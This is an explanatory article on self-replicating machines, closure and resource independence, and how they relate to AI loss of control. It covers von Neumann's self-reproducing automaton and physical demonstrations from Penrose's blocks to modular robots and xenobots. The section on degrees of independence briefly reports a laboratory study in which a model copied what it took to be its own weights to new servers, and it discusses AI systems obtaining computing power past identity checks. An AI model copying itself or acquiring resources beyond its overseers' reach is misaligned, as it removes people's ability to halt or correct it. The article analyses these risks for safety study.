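# Self-replicating machines and resource independence in discussions of loss of control

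## What counts as self-replication, self-sufficiency and loss of control

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a system that causes a working copy of itself to be built. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Machines reproduce in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), though only because people do the work for them. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the book the one time he wrote about machines taking control. John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s, and NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the product of a 1980 summer study, proposed a lunar factory that would build more lunar factories.

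AI systems depend on people for hardware, power and repairs, which people can in principle withhold. Writers on AI safety worry specifically that a system that supplied these for itself, and multiplied, would be much harder to stop that way. Such a system would not necessarily be out of control. Discussions of self-replication tend to conflate making copies, doing without outside supplies, and being beyond human control, but a machine can have one of these properties without the others.

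### Making copies

Anything that replicates needs material to build the copy from. The mathematician John Kemeny, whom NASA quotes, observed in 1955 that if reproduction meant creating something from nothing, human beings could not reproduce either. Living things make new organisms from the inert matter around them, so how hard replication is depends on what that matter is like. Suppose a robot finds another robot that is complete except for one fuse. If it inserts the fuse, it has, on a literal reading, made a copy of itself. The NASA team used this case to show that a designer can make replication trivial by starting with complicated enough parts.

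Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, captures the point with a ratio:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of its input parts

Where the inputs differ widely, Chirikjian divides the replicator's complexity by that of the most complicated input. The fuse-inserting robot then scores barely above one, since its most complicated input is nearly a whole robot. A bacterium might score in the millions if we count amino acids, lipids and nucleotide bases as its parts, and Chirikjian puts the physical replicators that engineers had built by 2022 at tens or hundreds. These are rough orders of magnitude at best. He leaves open whether complexity means the number of components, the energy used to make them, or the length of the program that controls their manufacture. But the ratio explains why a microprocessor is an awkward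 input. It packs a great deal of earlier manufacturing into one small part, which keeps the score low however sophisticated the final assembly is.

The copy need not be exact. NASA's planners, for example, expected engineers on Earth to remotely redesign each new lunar factory to improve or enlarge it. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, distinguish machines that only reproduce from "evo-replicators", which would also evolve by natural selection, and "maker-replicators", which would also make useful goods. NASA's factory is a maker-replicator, and so is one version of the molecular assembler, a hypothetical device that would build products, possibly including copies of itself, by placing molecules precisely.

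The number of machines grows exponentially when copies make further copies. If a machine takes a year to build another, and every machine keeps building, one machine becomes two after one year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten. The doubling time in this example is one year. A population that starts at N₀ with doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. Half of the 1,024 machines are built in the final year, which is why this kind of growth can look negligible for most of its course.

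The seed is the set of machines that starts the process. In NASA's scenario, it weighed 100 tons. An industrial explosion is the rapid growth in physical output that results when automated factories use their output to build more automated factories. Its theoretical speed limit is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

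### Doing without outside supplies

Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicator can supply. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide it into three requirements. Matter closure means the system can handle and shape all the materials that go into it. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right forms. Information closure means it can command and control every process involved. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls for nearly 100% closure in all three and treats this as the most critical issue for self-replication.

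Closure can usefully be treated as a property of a set of machines, since no single machine has to make everything. The machines in a self-replicating factory turn raw material into more of the factory's own machines, rather than into some other product as on an ordinary production line. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (2014) explains this for a cell. Building one machine may take several others, including one of its own kind, and when all have finished their tasks the factory has at least two of each.

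Freitas and Merkle offer the factory system of the United States as proof that full closure of matter and energy is possible. This is reasonable as a claim about machines and materials, because American factories can together make the things they consist of. But those factories also rely on millions of workers for labour and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but have not written down. The example therefore doesn't show whether information closure is possible without people.

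An imported part, which engineers sometimes call a "vitamin", is a component that a replicator cannot make and must receive from outside. Chirikjian's examples are computers, lasers and some chemical reagents, which are light enough to ship to the Moon while robots there make the heavy structural pieces from local material. Importing these parts is a sensible way to get a useful factory sooner, but it means that a closure figure by weight can mislead badly. A factory that makes 99% of its own mass but none of its chips stops expanding when its chip supply is cut off.

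A limited supply of parts would slow the machines in the earlier example, which double in number every year. If each machine needs one imported chip, the supplier ships 100 chips a year, and nobody can stockpile them, the population still reaches 128 in year seven but then grows linearly, by 100 machines a year. It reaches 428 in year ten instead of 1,024. Chirikjian argues that a replicator with a deliberate bottleneck in its supplies is safer than one that could copy itself without limit.

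That safety argument depends on who controls the bottleneck, which closure alone does not determine. The relevant property is resource independence, the ability to obtain energy, materials, hardware and repair without the consent or labour of people. A system can achieve this through closure, by making what it needs, but it can also find or take what it needs. A deer, for example, does not grow the grass it eats, but it can eat without a farmer's permission. Similarly, a thief has very little closure but has some resource independence for a while.

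### Being beyond human control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. It defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary instead says there is "no clear path to regaining control". A system with a working off switch that would be extremely costly to use could meet the first definition but not the second. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the first, on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic cases, and bases its classification of incidents on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

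*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a wider definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. This definition covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it lists self-replication as one possible source, along with deception, power-seeking and several others. A model that evaded a single shutdown command in a laboratory could arguably meet the European definition, but it would not meet the safety report's if an engineer could cut its power a minute later.

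The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists replication as one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, alongside deception, persuasion and the evasion of oversight. In the report, capabilities are only one of three conditions for loss of control. The system would also need a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. A perfectly obedient program that can copy itself very well has the capability but lacks the propensity.

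Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that they gradually lose control. The safety report's chapter on loss of control deals with the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms under loss of control, and adds that people might deliberately release a highly agentic system. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. Some find them implausible, and others think they could end in human extinction.

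### Four cases

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. It copies well and supplies nothing for itself: other people bought the computers and pay for the electricity. The worm's author often cannot call it back, so in a loose sense it is out of control. But the owners of the computers can patch them, wipe them or switch them off. With many thousands of owners that is slow and expensive, and it is seldom hopeless. (An ordinary worm is also not a general-purpose AI system, so the safety report's definition does not reach it at all.)

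A bacterium in broth also copies itself, and by Chirikjian's measure it ranks far above any robot. It still needs a medium that contains sugars, amino acids, trace metals and water. In a sealed flask, a technician can stop its growth by no longer adding broth. If the same bacterium is in a warm gut or a pond where it can feed, the technician can't stop it this way. The organism and its closure are unchanged, but its resource independence is greater.

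NASA's lunar factory was to copy itself from local materials while people on Earth controlled and reprogrammed it remotely. Freitas and Merkle would still call it self-replicating, since they apply the term to any industry that produces all of its own structure, whether or not people control it. In terms of closure, the factory would supply its own matter and energy but import its instructions. People could therefore control it only through those instructions. If the machines stopped following them, there would be few deliveries to cancel, because the factory would run on lunar soil and sunlight. The designers doubted that an uncrewed site would always be practical, and thought a few people might have to stay there to deal with unforeseen faults.

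The passive form of loss of control requires neither replication nor resource independence. An AI system that runs a power plant, for example, makes no copies and depends on fuel, spare parts and maintenance crews. But a city may need the plant so badly that shutting the AI system down means a blackout, and after some years there may be no staff left who could run the plant by hand. The operators could still halt the system, so they would still have some control by the safety report's definition, but halting it would do more harm than before, perhaps enough to be "extremely costly".

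### Four degrees of independence

Claims about "self-replicating AI" can refer to anything from a program that copies a file to an industry that needs no people. Dividing this range into four degrees is enough to distinguish the claims.

| Degree | What the system obtains for itself | What it still needs from people | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied program on borrowed computers | More copies of its own code | Computers, electricity, repair | The owners of the computers |
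| A program that pays for its computers | Money and rented computing power | Customers, hosting companies, the whole hardware industry | Hosting companies, banks, chip makers |
| A factory that imports some parts | Most of its structure, tools and energy | Chips, motors or other parts it cannot make | Whoever makes or ships those parts |
| A complete industrial base | Everything, including chips and repair | Nothing | Nobody, by withholding supplies |

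The two software rows describe autonomous replication, in which an AI program copies itself to other computers and obtains the means to keep running there. Copying is the easier part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that the experimenters had presented as its own. Buying computing power is harder, because sellers ask customers to identify themselves. The report judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass such identity checks, but the test results it prints are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

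A program that pays for its computers no longer has to hide from their owners, but it has gained no closure in matter or energy. Every processor it rents came from a factory that people run, and somebody will have to replace that processor when it fails. The step from renting computers to making them is by far the largest in the table, and success at the software degrees is poor evidence that a system could take it.

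The factory row covers a wide range. NASA's list of milestones runs from a system that duplicates itself using finished parts and subassemblies supplied by people, to one that needs only feedstock (processed material such as metal stock), to one that starts from raw materials. At each step, the replicator takes over work that people or other factories did before. Even a design that processes raw materials stays in this row if it imports its most complicated components.

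In the last row, the industrial base imports no parts. If AI systems ran such a base and could survive and grow in number even with all people gone, they would be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. They might still obey people, and a complete industrial base that follows its owners' orders is under control in every sense the safety report gives the word. But its owners could no longer stop it by cutting off its imports, so they would have to rely on their orders or on force.

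## Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself

A factory that made all of its own machines would need instructions for every one of them, including whichever machine follows the instructions. In the 1940s it was unclear whether this was possible even in principle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and any machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of its product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. On this reasoning, each generation of machines has to be simpler than the one before. But organisms plainly do produce others like themselves, and over the course of evolution simple ones have had far more elaborate descendants. Von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), remarked that both conclusions feel obvious although they contradict each other. (The logician Arthur Burks completed and published the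 book after von Neumann's death in 1957, using lectures from 1949 and a manuscript from 1952–53.)

A second difficulty arises if the machine has to carry its own plan. A complete plan of the machine would then include a plan of the plan, which would include a plan of that, and so on without end. Von Neumann gave a concrete example using machines laid out as patterns on a grid of cells. The plan lists the state of every cell in the rectangle that the machine occupies, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position, with a punctuation mark after each entry. For a rectangle of N cells, the plan takes up at least 2N + 12 cells. A machine of 100 cells therefore needs a plan of at least 212 cells, which cannot fit inside it, and a machine big enough to hold that plan would need a longer plan.

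### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann solved this problem by using a description of the machine that does not describe itself. The machine has three working parts and this separate description, which in his first version is a chain of rigid pieces. A joint with a side piece stands for one, and a bare joint stands for zero.

The constructor, A, reads the description of a machine and assembles that machine from ready-made parts. It is a universal constructor, meaning it can build any machine made of those parts if it has the right description. The copier, B, duplicates a description piece by piece without acting on it. The controller, C, switches on A and B in the right order, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and releases it.

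Let φ(X) be the description of a machine X. If X is a pump, A, B and C together produce a pump with its description attached, and nothing has replicated. Von Neumann let X be the combination A + B + C, abbreviated here as M. One full cycle then runs as follows.

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The machine carries one description of itself | M + φ(M) |
| 1 | C switches on B, which uses up the description and makes three copies | M + 3φ(M) |
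| 2 | C switches on A, which builds a new M from one copy and uses it up | 2M + 2φ(M) |
| 3 | C attaches one copy to the new machine and releases it | Two complete machines, each M + φ(M) |

In the 1949 lectures, the copier B makes only two copies of the description. The offspring then gets a description, but the parent is left without one and can't reproduce again. Burks pointed out that a third copy would fix this. In the later manuscript, reading the description does not destroy it, and the constructor A builds before B copies.

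A, B and C work for any X, so a designer can finish all three before choosing X, and then write down the description of the finished machine. The design is therefore not circular, even though C helps to build something that contains C. The description covers only A, B and C. It doesn't have to describe itself, so its length is finite.

The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as data. A workshop might similarly have a manual that explains how to build the workshop, including its photocopier. A worker follows the manual to build a second workshop, then photocopies the manual and leaves the copy there. The manual needs no page that reproduces the manual, because the photocopier can copy any document. B likewise has a fixed size but can copy a description of any length, which is why the argument that a maker must always be more complex than its product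 fails. Shirt-Ediss (2016) explains in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* that without B, the offspring has no operating instructions and never does anything, while without A, nothing physically new appears.

Von Neumann's machine builds its copy from a description instead of by examining itself. In 1949 he gave a practical reason for this. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already listed, whereas a description laid out as a chain has a beginning and an end. He later gave a deeper reason. To identify a part, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the reaction, and in a working machine that stimulus may set off other parts and change the thing being copied. A description doesn't change while the copier reads it. He also thought it very likely that a machine that worked out its own description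 by examining itself would run into logical paradoxes, but he did not prove this.

DNA is used in the same two ways, though von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone knew its structure. Cells interpret it to make proteins, and copy it without interpreting it before they divide. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* matches A to the ribosomes, which assemble proteins, B to the enzyme DNA polymerase, and C to the molecules that switch genes on and off. The match is loose, because von Neumann's machine assembles a copy beside itself, while a cell, as Shirt-Ediss notes, grows, duplicates its components and splits, so the parent no longer exists afterwards. He also matches B to the spindle apparatus instead of DNA polymerase.

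### How complicated a replicator has to be

Von Neumann also wanted machines that could produce something more complicated than themselves. He added a fourth part, D, which can be any machine. If the description covers A + B + C + D, each cycle produces another replicator together with a D, much as a self-copying factory could also make useful goods. A random change to the description of D produces offspring that have a different D and pass the change on. If the change affects A, B or C instead, the offspring will probably be sterile. This resembles mutation in organisms, where most random changes do harm and a few are heritable.

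From this he inferred a complexity threshold, a minimum number of parts below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. A suitably organised machine above the threshold can build machines equal or superior to itself, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but he admitted that he had no good estimate and that nobody yet had a proper definition of complication. His design does show that machines need not degenerate from one generation to the next.

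Much simpler systems can also copy themselves. *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics* (Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk, 2002) describes a simulation called JohnnyVon, in which T-shaped particles of two types, representing 0 and 1, drift in a virtual liquid. A chain of particles attracts loose ones, which link up alongside it. The particles in the chain pass signals to their neighbours to establish whether the copy is complete, and once it is, the two chains push apart. Each copy is a mirror image of the chain that made it. Given enough time, replicating chains also form without an initial chain, although the designers deliberately made this rare.

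JohnnyVon needs so little because its chains only copy a string and its particles come with most of the machinery built in. Each particle's internal controls can take 144 states. If we measure complexity by counting particles, a chain of ten would score only about ten on Chirikjian's ratio of a replicator's complexity to that of its inputs. According to *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995), the computer scientist Christopher Langton had already shown that a machine need not be a universal constructor to reproduce itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Barry McMullin making a similar point, that universality is absurdly excessive for a machine that only has to replicate. Von Neumann's threshold is therefore best read as a claim about general-purpose constructors, which are closer to what a self-copying factory would need.

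### Robots among loose parts and patterns on a grid

Von Neumann planned five models of self-reproduction but worked on only two in any detail. In the kinematic model, a robot floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed a list of the eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture in 1948. Four kinds handle signals, and the other four are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, an organ that welds parts together, and one that cuts them apart. When a part drifts into contact with the robot, the robot tests it to identify it. For example, a girder carries no signal, and a muscle contracts.

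The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that a grid would be easier to treat mathematically, and this became the cellular model. The model is a cellular automaton, an infinite grid of square cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell is in one of 29 states and interacts directly only with its four immediate neighbours. Some states pass a signal in one direction, and some combine signals. One state is effectively blank, and others are stages that a blank cell goes through as incoming signals turn it into another kind of cell.

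A machine in this world is a stationary pattern of cell states. It builds another by extending an arm of cells across blank territory and setting the cells there one by one, as its description specifies. The new machine stays inert until the parent sends it a starting signal. Moving a finished machine would be about as complicated as reproducing it, so the parent has to choose a clear site beforehand. If it used the same site twice, it would overwrite its first offspring, or the first offspring, by now active, would disrupt the work. Von Neumann solved this with a rule that changes the coordinates each time so that no two descendants collide.

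The grid made an exact proof possible, but von Neumann's manuscript ends before he had finished designing the unit that reads the description, and it contains errors, some of which required considerable redesign. Burks corrected these and showed how to finish the machine. The design is an existence proof, and von Neumann did not claim that it was the smallest or the best. The grid also makes the model less relevant to engineering. Smith and colleagues object that real replication always involves moving pieces of matter through continuous space, which cellular automata represent poorly.

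### A mechanical design from 2024

Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, returns to moving parts and tries to specify what A and B would consist of. Everything is made of five types of small cube. Simple blocks are inert building material, and Dissolvable blocks are temporary filler. A Mover expands to twice its length on a timer and pushes whatever is in front of it. A Gluer joins adjacent blocks, and a Sorter has a ridge that fits only certain grooves.

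These make up six kinds of machine. The Sorter identifies loose blocks by the grooves on their undersides. Each type of block has its own Recycler, which loads it onto a carrier shaped to fit one code word. The Decoder presses carriers against a coded tape until one fits, then pushes off that carrier's block. Repeating this produces a stream of blocks in the right order. The Builder glues the stream into sheets and the sheets into a solid object. Together these four kinds serve as von Neumann's constructor, and the other two serve as his copier. The Stick-Maker glues Simple blocks together in threes, and the Copier presses these sticks against the tape so that they take on its pattern.

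Lano counts 19 machines: seven Sorters, eight Recyclers and one each of the others. At roughly 120 blocks each, they total about 2,280 blocks. Lano puts the tape at another 72,960, which still leaves the total far below the millions in von Neumann's design. The tape figure is hard to reconstruct, since one eight-block code word for each of the 2,280 blocks would come to only 18,240. The count of 19 machines is probably too low, because it assumes eight distinguishable types of block, and every additional type needs its own Recycler. Movers and Gluers come in versions with different directions or timings, and elsewhere Lano puts the number of types at around sixteen.

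Fourteen rules govern this world, and several make self-replication easier. Blocks occupy whole-number positions and move one unit at a time. Glued structures never break, however hard a Mover pushes them. There is no gravity or viscosity, and the supply of blocks is practically unlimited. Other rules make self-replication harder. Nothing can rotate, so the Sorter recognises only about 4% of randomly oriented blocks, and a Builder can't turn the machines it makes.

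Lano simulated the machines individually and never ran a complete system that copied itself. The paper doesn't explain how the machines pass material to one another, how finished machines get into position or how a controller coordinates them, and Lano concludes that C appears to be significantly more complex than von Neumann indicated. Lano's stated aim was to show that self-replication is tractable and "within the reach of current technology", but the simulations support only the narrower claim that most of the separate jobs have simple mechanical solutions under the simulation's rules.

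### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann's design addresses closure of information, in that the machine holds the instructions and control it needs to copy itself. The design takes the supply of matter and energy for granted. Von Neumann said that by assuming ready-made parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also saw that the choice of parts could make the result trivial, as with the robot that lacks only a fuse. His own list of parts includes muscles and signal-processing organs, and neither the lectures nor the manuscript explains how a machine would make those from raw material.

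Von Neumann left energy out of his first attempt and considered adding a battery to the list of parts later. But the battery would be another imported part, and something would still have to charge it.

The proof also assumes that every cell on the grid follows its rule every time. Von Neumann knew that real components are not this reliable, and in the same lectures he estimated how reliable they would have to be if a single failure could disable a whole machine. A computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, could run for seven hours between errors only if a tube failed about once in 10 trillion operations, and real tubes failed more often. Errors also accumulate during construction. If a copy takes a million steps and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, only about 37% of copies have no faults. Organisms survive because they detect many errors and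 work around them, which he thought would require parts with considerable autonomy. One of the five models he planned was probabilistic, but he is not known to have left any completed work on it.

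## Machines that have built copies, parts or tools of their own

Von Neumann never built his robot, but since the 1950s several groups have built physical machines that do part of what he described. Most of these machines assemble a copy from components that people made beforehand. The components range from plywood pieces to joints with their own motors and microcontrollers, so how much a demonstration proves depends largely on what people supplied and what they did while the machine ran.

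### Wooden blocks and toy trains

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the first known physical replicator was a pair of small blocks that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, described in 1957. They cut two types of block, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite (a hard rubber) and put them on a track where they could slide but not pass one another. When someone shook the track, the loose blocks collided but did not join. If the track also held an A and a B already hooked together, blocks that hit this pair tipped so that they could hook together too, forming more AB pairs. The blocks could also hook in the order BA, and starting with a BA pair produced only BA pairs.

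The seed passed on one piece of information, the order of the two blocks. The Penroses had built everything else into the blocks' shapes, and the shaking supplied the energy.

Penrose (1959), in *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself*, wrote that he and Roger wanted to avoid "prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells". His more ambitious replicators still needed intricate parts. One consisted of two columns hooked together, each a stack of five blocks with levers, hooks and a blocking device. It moved around a shaken surface among loose columns. When a loose column joined the pair, it released one of the two hooks holding the original columns together and set the blocking device so only one more column could attach. The next column released the second hook, and the group of four split down the middle into two identical pairs.

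The mathematician Edward Moore built his own copy of the simplest version and reported in 1962 that it worked reasonably well. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, the *Montreal Gazette* worried in 1958 that such work might lead to a replicator that got "out of control". The blocks stopped copying whenever the shaking stopped or the loose blocks ran out.

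Homer Jacobson of Brooklyn College used the sort of parts that Penrose had avoided. In 1958 he adapted a model railway so that two kinds of self-propelled engine, called heads and tails, circled a loop of track with several sidings. No pairs formed until Jacobson placed a head and a tail together on one siding. When a free head came past, the parked head detected it and signalled the parked tail, which switched the points so that the passing engine rolled onto the next siding. The next free tail followed it there and completed a second pair. The first pair then switched itself off and the second became active.

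Each pair made only one copy, so the number of pairs grew by one per cycle instead of doubling. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, much of the process depended on the track, which spaced the engines out, stopped them at the ends of the sidings and cut their motors. Every head already carried its instructions when it arrived, so the railway had no equivalent of von Neumann's copier. Jacobson designed a version in which the replicator would punch its plan into a blank card on a passing engine, but he apparently never built it. He called his models "simple assemblies of complex parts" and said that living things were the opposite.

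### Robots that put together other robots

Jacobson first imagined a machine that searched a junkyard for parts and assembled them, but he could not see how its motor would pick up another motor like itself and set it down accurately some distance away. He settled on trains because the engines could drive themselves into position.

Later robots handled their parts directly. In the early 2000s Chirikjian and his students built mobile robots from LEGO kits that assembled another robot by moving a few preassembled units, including motors and a programmable controller, into place. In 1995 the computer scientist Nick Szabo had set the harder challenge of making a replicator from LEGO robot kits and similarly basic parts. He predicted that nobody would manage it within ten years. Whether he was right depends on whether robots like Chirikjian's count.

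*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), one of two demonstrations published in *Nature* that year, describes autonomous robots built from robotic cubes. The robots reproduced by assembling more cubes of the same kind, but the cubes came ready-made.

Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how to copy something when its parts arrive in random order. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes how they floated many small robotic blocks on an air table, which shook them about. Each block had hooks, sensors to identify its neighbours, and a program that determined which blocks it should hold on to. Blocks stayed together only if they matched. A correct chain made more chains of the same kind likelier to form, so their number could grow exponentially until the loose blocks ran out.

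Griffith's blocks used Penrose's method, but each contained a computer. They also added the error correction that von Neumann's proof had left out, because they could detect a wrong attachment and undo it. The drawback was that every part needed sensing and computing power before any copying began.

Another MIT group later looked at uses for self-copying robots. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) designed a robot that moves like an inchworm across a lattice of hollow blocks and adds blocks to it. Some of the blocks carry power and data, so the robot can be made of the same kind of block it builds with. At each point in a job, a planning program decides whether a robot should work on the structure, copy itself or build a larger robot.

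The advantage grows with the size of the job. A cube with n blocks along each side contains n³ blocks, and a robot has to carry each one a distance roughly proportional to n, so a single robot needs time proportional to n⁴ to build it. If that robot first builds a team of n robots, the time falls to about n³. If the team includes large robots that carry many blocks at once, it falls to about n². With 16 blocks to a side, the three times are 65,536, 4,096 and 256 in relative units. Building the team adds little time by comparison, because four doublings turn one robot into 16. But the calculation assumes that enough pickup stations keep supplying finished blocks, and in the planning program the stock of robot parts is finite.

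Abdel-Rahman and colleagues showed the replication in simulation. They also built the robot and its modules, using commercially printed circuit boards, off-the-shelf motors and a battery pack, but the magnetic joints between modules were too weak for one robot to assemble another. The group's director, Neil Gershenfeld, told MIT News that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away.

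By 2024 the group had built a physical version. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder joints that the robot can melt and re-form. The robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. To make a second robot, a person placed each new module at a feeding point, and the first robot picked it up and stacked it on the others. The unfinished second robot then heated the joint to solder the module on. When the remaining positions were out of the first robot's reach, the second robot bent over to bring them closer.

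Each joint took about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints in a robot took about 42 minutes, not counting movement. Someone had to wire up the power early in the process, and a central computer planned the movements and sent commands over Wi-Fi. The finished robot then helped the first one build a small beam, but neither built a third robot.

Reliability would limit longer runs. When the engineers walked a robot back and forth along a beam, it failed 7.1% of the time, mainly because it could not detect a failed step. If that is the rate per step, a robot has about a 48% chance of taking ten steps without a failure.

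### Robots that grow by adding modules

Growth is easier to achieve than replication because a machine can get bigger without producing a second machine. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University studied growth using a module called the Truss Link. The module is a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams, extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnetic connectors at its ends. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards.

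The main experiment used seven links on a carpeted, sloping course 3.9 metres long. Six started as separate bars. Three joined into a triangle and the other three into a three-pointed star, and the two shapes combined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a 10-degree slope. The gain came entirely from a shorter walking cycle, which fell from 36 seconds to 16. The robot covered less ground per cycle than before, and its speed varied a great deal.

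A person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment, by sending individual commands or starting a prewritten sequence of movements. Folding into a tetrahedron was especially hard to learn. Over 37 attempts, the operator practised while the team moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the final adjustment. The team's definition of robot metabolism rules out new types of component and physical help from other kinds of machine, but not remote control.

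Wyder and colleagues also estimated how often the same shapes would form by accident. They simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each in which the links received random commands. The flat diamond appeared in 44.3% of runs, partly because the links started close together, and the tetrahedron never appeared. They still concluded that tetrahedra would have formed with more runs, and that links could therefore grow even if they moved at random. This reasoning is weak because it relies on the success of an operator who was trying to make a tetrahedron.

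Another of the Columbia experiments came closer to reproduction. A robot with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached down through a gap and lifted the point where a triangle and a star were joined. The links underneath moved into position to complete a new tetrahedron, and the new robot crawled away about ten minutes after the start. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final one succeeded in three out of ten attempts. The parent had seven links, including the walking stick, and its offspring had six, so the offspring would have needed to find a stick before it could help assemble another robot in the same way.

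The robots could also replace a failed part. One of them latched onto a spare link, dropped a walking stick that was standing in for a dead one, and picked up the spare to use instead. This kind of repair works only while somebody keeps making links, each of which contains more than $200 worth of materials.

### Living cells as building material

Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that move around in a dish. Researchers shape them according to designs tested in computer simulations. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots could push loose cells together into new clusters, which also became xenobots. Brown called them the first self-replicating living robots in the university's announcement of the discovery, *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*.

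The researchers supplied the loose cells, and the xenobots only gathered them. *Mind the matter* says that xenobots replicate when they encounter "naive" (not yet specialised) stem cells, and that the offspring resemble their parents in form and abilities. Each cell already has its own metabolism, can move and stick to other cells, and is more complicated than any robot in this section.

In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman presents starting with living material as the advantage of the method. Making fluids and rubber wriggle takes careful design, and making them do anything else takes more, so he prefers material that is already alive. He writes that the work still required planning but amounted to putting the right material into the right shape.

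### Machines that make parts and tools

Unlike the robots described so far, which only join finished parts, the open-source 3D printer RepRap makes components for another printer. It builds them from melted plastic filament, a much simpler starting material than a robotic cube. But a person has to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and screws, and assemble the second printer by hand.

People often describe such a printer by the share of its own parts that it can print, but this figure depends heavily on how they count. An imaginary printer with 60 printed parts, 40 other components and 300 nuts, bolts and washers prints 15% of its parts if every piece counts, but 60% if fasteners are excluded. Splitting each printed part into two smaller ones would raise the second figure to 75%, although the printer could do nothing new. A count also treats a plastic bracket and a circuit board as one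 part each. Measuring by weight or cost would give different figures, and none of these measures includes the labour of assembling the printer.

Machine tools have made parts for other machine tools for much longer. A lathe can turn shafts for another lathe, and a milling machine can cut flat surfaces and slots for both. Historians of engineering have sometimes said that machine tools are the only machines that can reproduce themselves, though they took it for granted that a machinist would direct the cutting and assemble the parts. One machine tool can make only a small share of its own parts, but by some accounts a workshop with about a dozen kinds can make nearly all the parts for its own tools, at least if they have no electronic controls.

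In a 1957 lecture, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed treating a whole workshop as the replicator. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted to find the simplest workshop, which he called a "technical germ-cell", that could copy all its own machines and then grow into a complete industrial plant. The lecture did not explain what would control the machines, a job that machinists do in an ordinary workshop. Zuse later built prototypes of some components.

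AI models have recently begun to do some of the work of designing tools. *VLMgineer* (2025) describes a system for robots facing a task they cannot do with their existing equipment. The system prompts a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to write code for the shape of a new tool and a plan of the movements for using it. An evolutionary search then varies and selects among these designs over several rounds, improving the tool and movements together. On a set of everyday handling tasks that the researchers devised, the resulting designs outperformed both existing tools made for people and tools that the model designed to a human's specification.

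A robot that designs its own scoop or hook may be able to do work that previously needed a person to design the tool. This matters for closure of information, because a factory without people would constantly need new tools and have nobody to design them. But a printer or workshop still has to make each tool, and a better tool only lets the robot do more with the arms and motors it already has. Toolmaking could therefore make a replicating factory more capable without bringing it any closer to making its own chips.

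### Whether assembly from modules counts as replication

A common objection to most of these demonstrations is that the machines only assemble parts that already contain everything difficult to make, so they don't replicate. The table compares the parts each machine was given with what it added.

| Demonstration | Most complex part supplied | What the machine added | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
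| Penrose's simplest blocks, 1957 | A shaped piece of plywood | Tipped loose blocks so that they hooked in the same order | Cut the blocks, placed the seed, shook the track |
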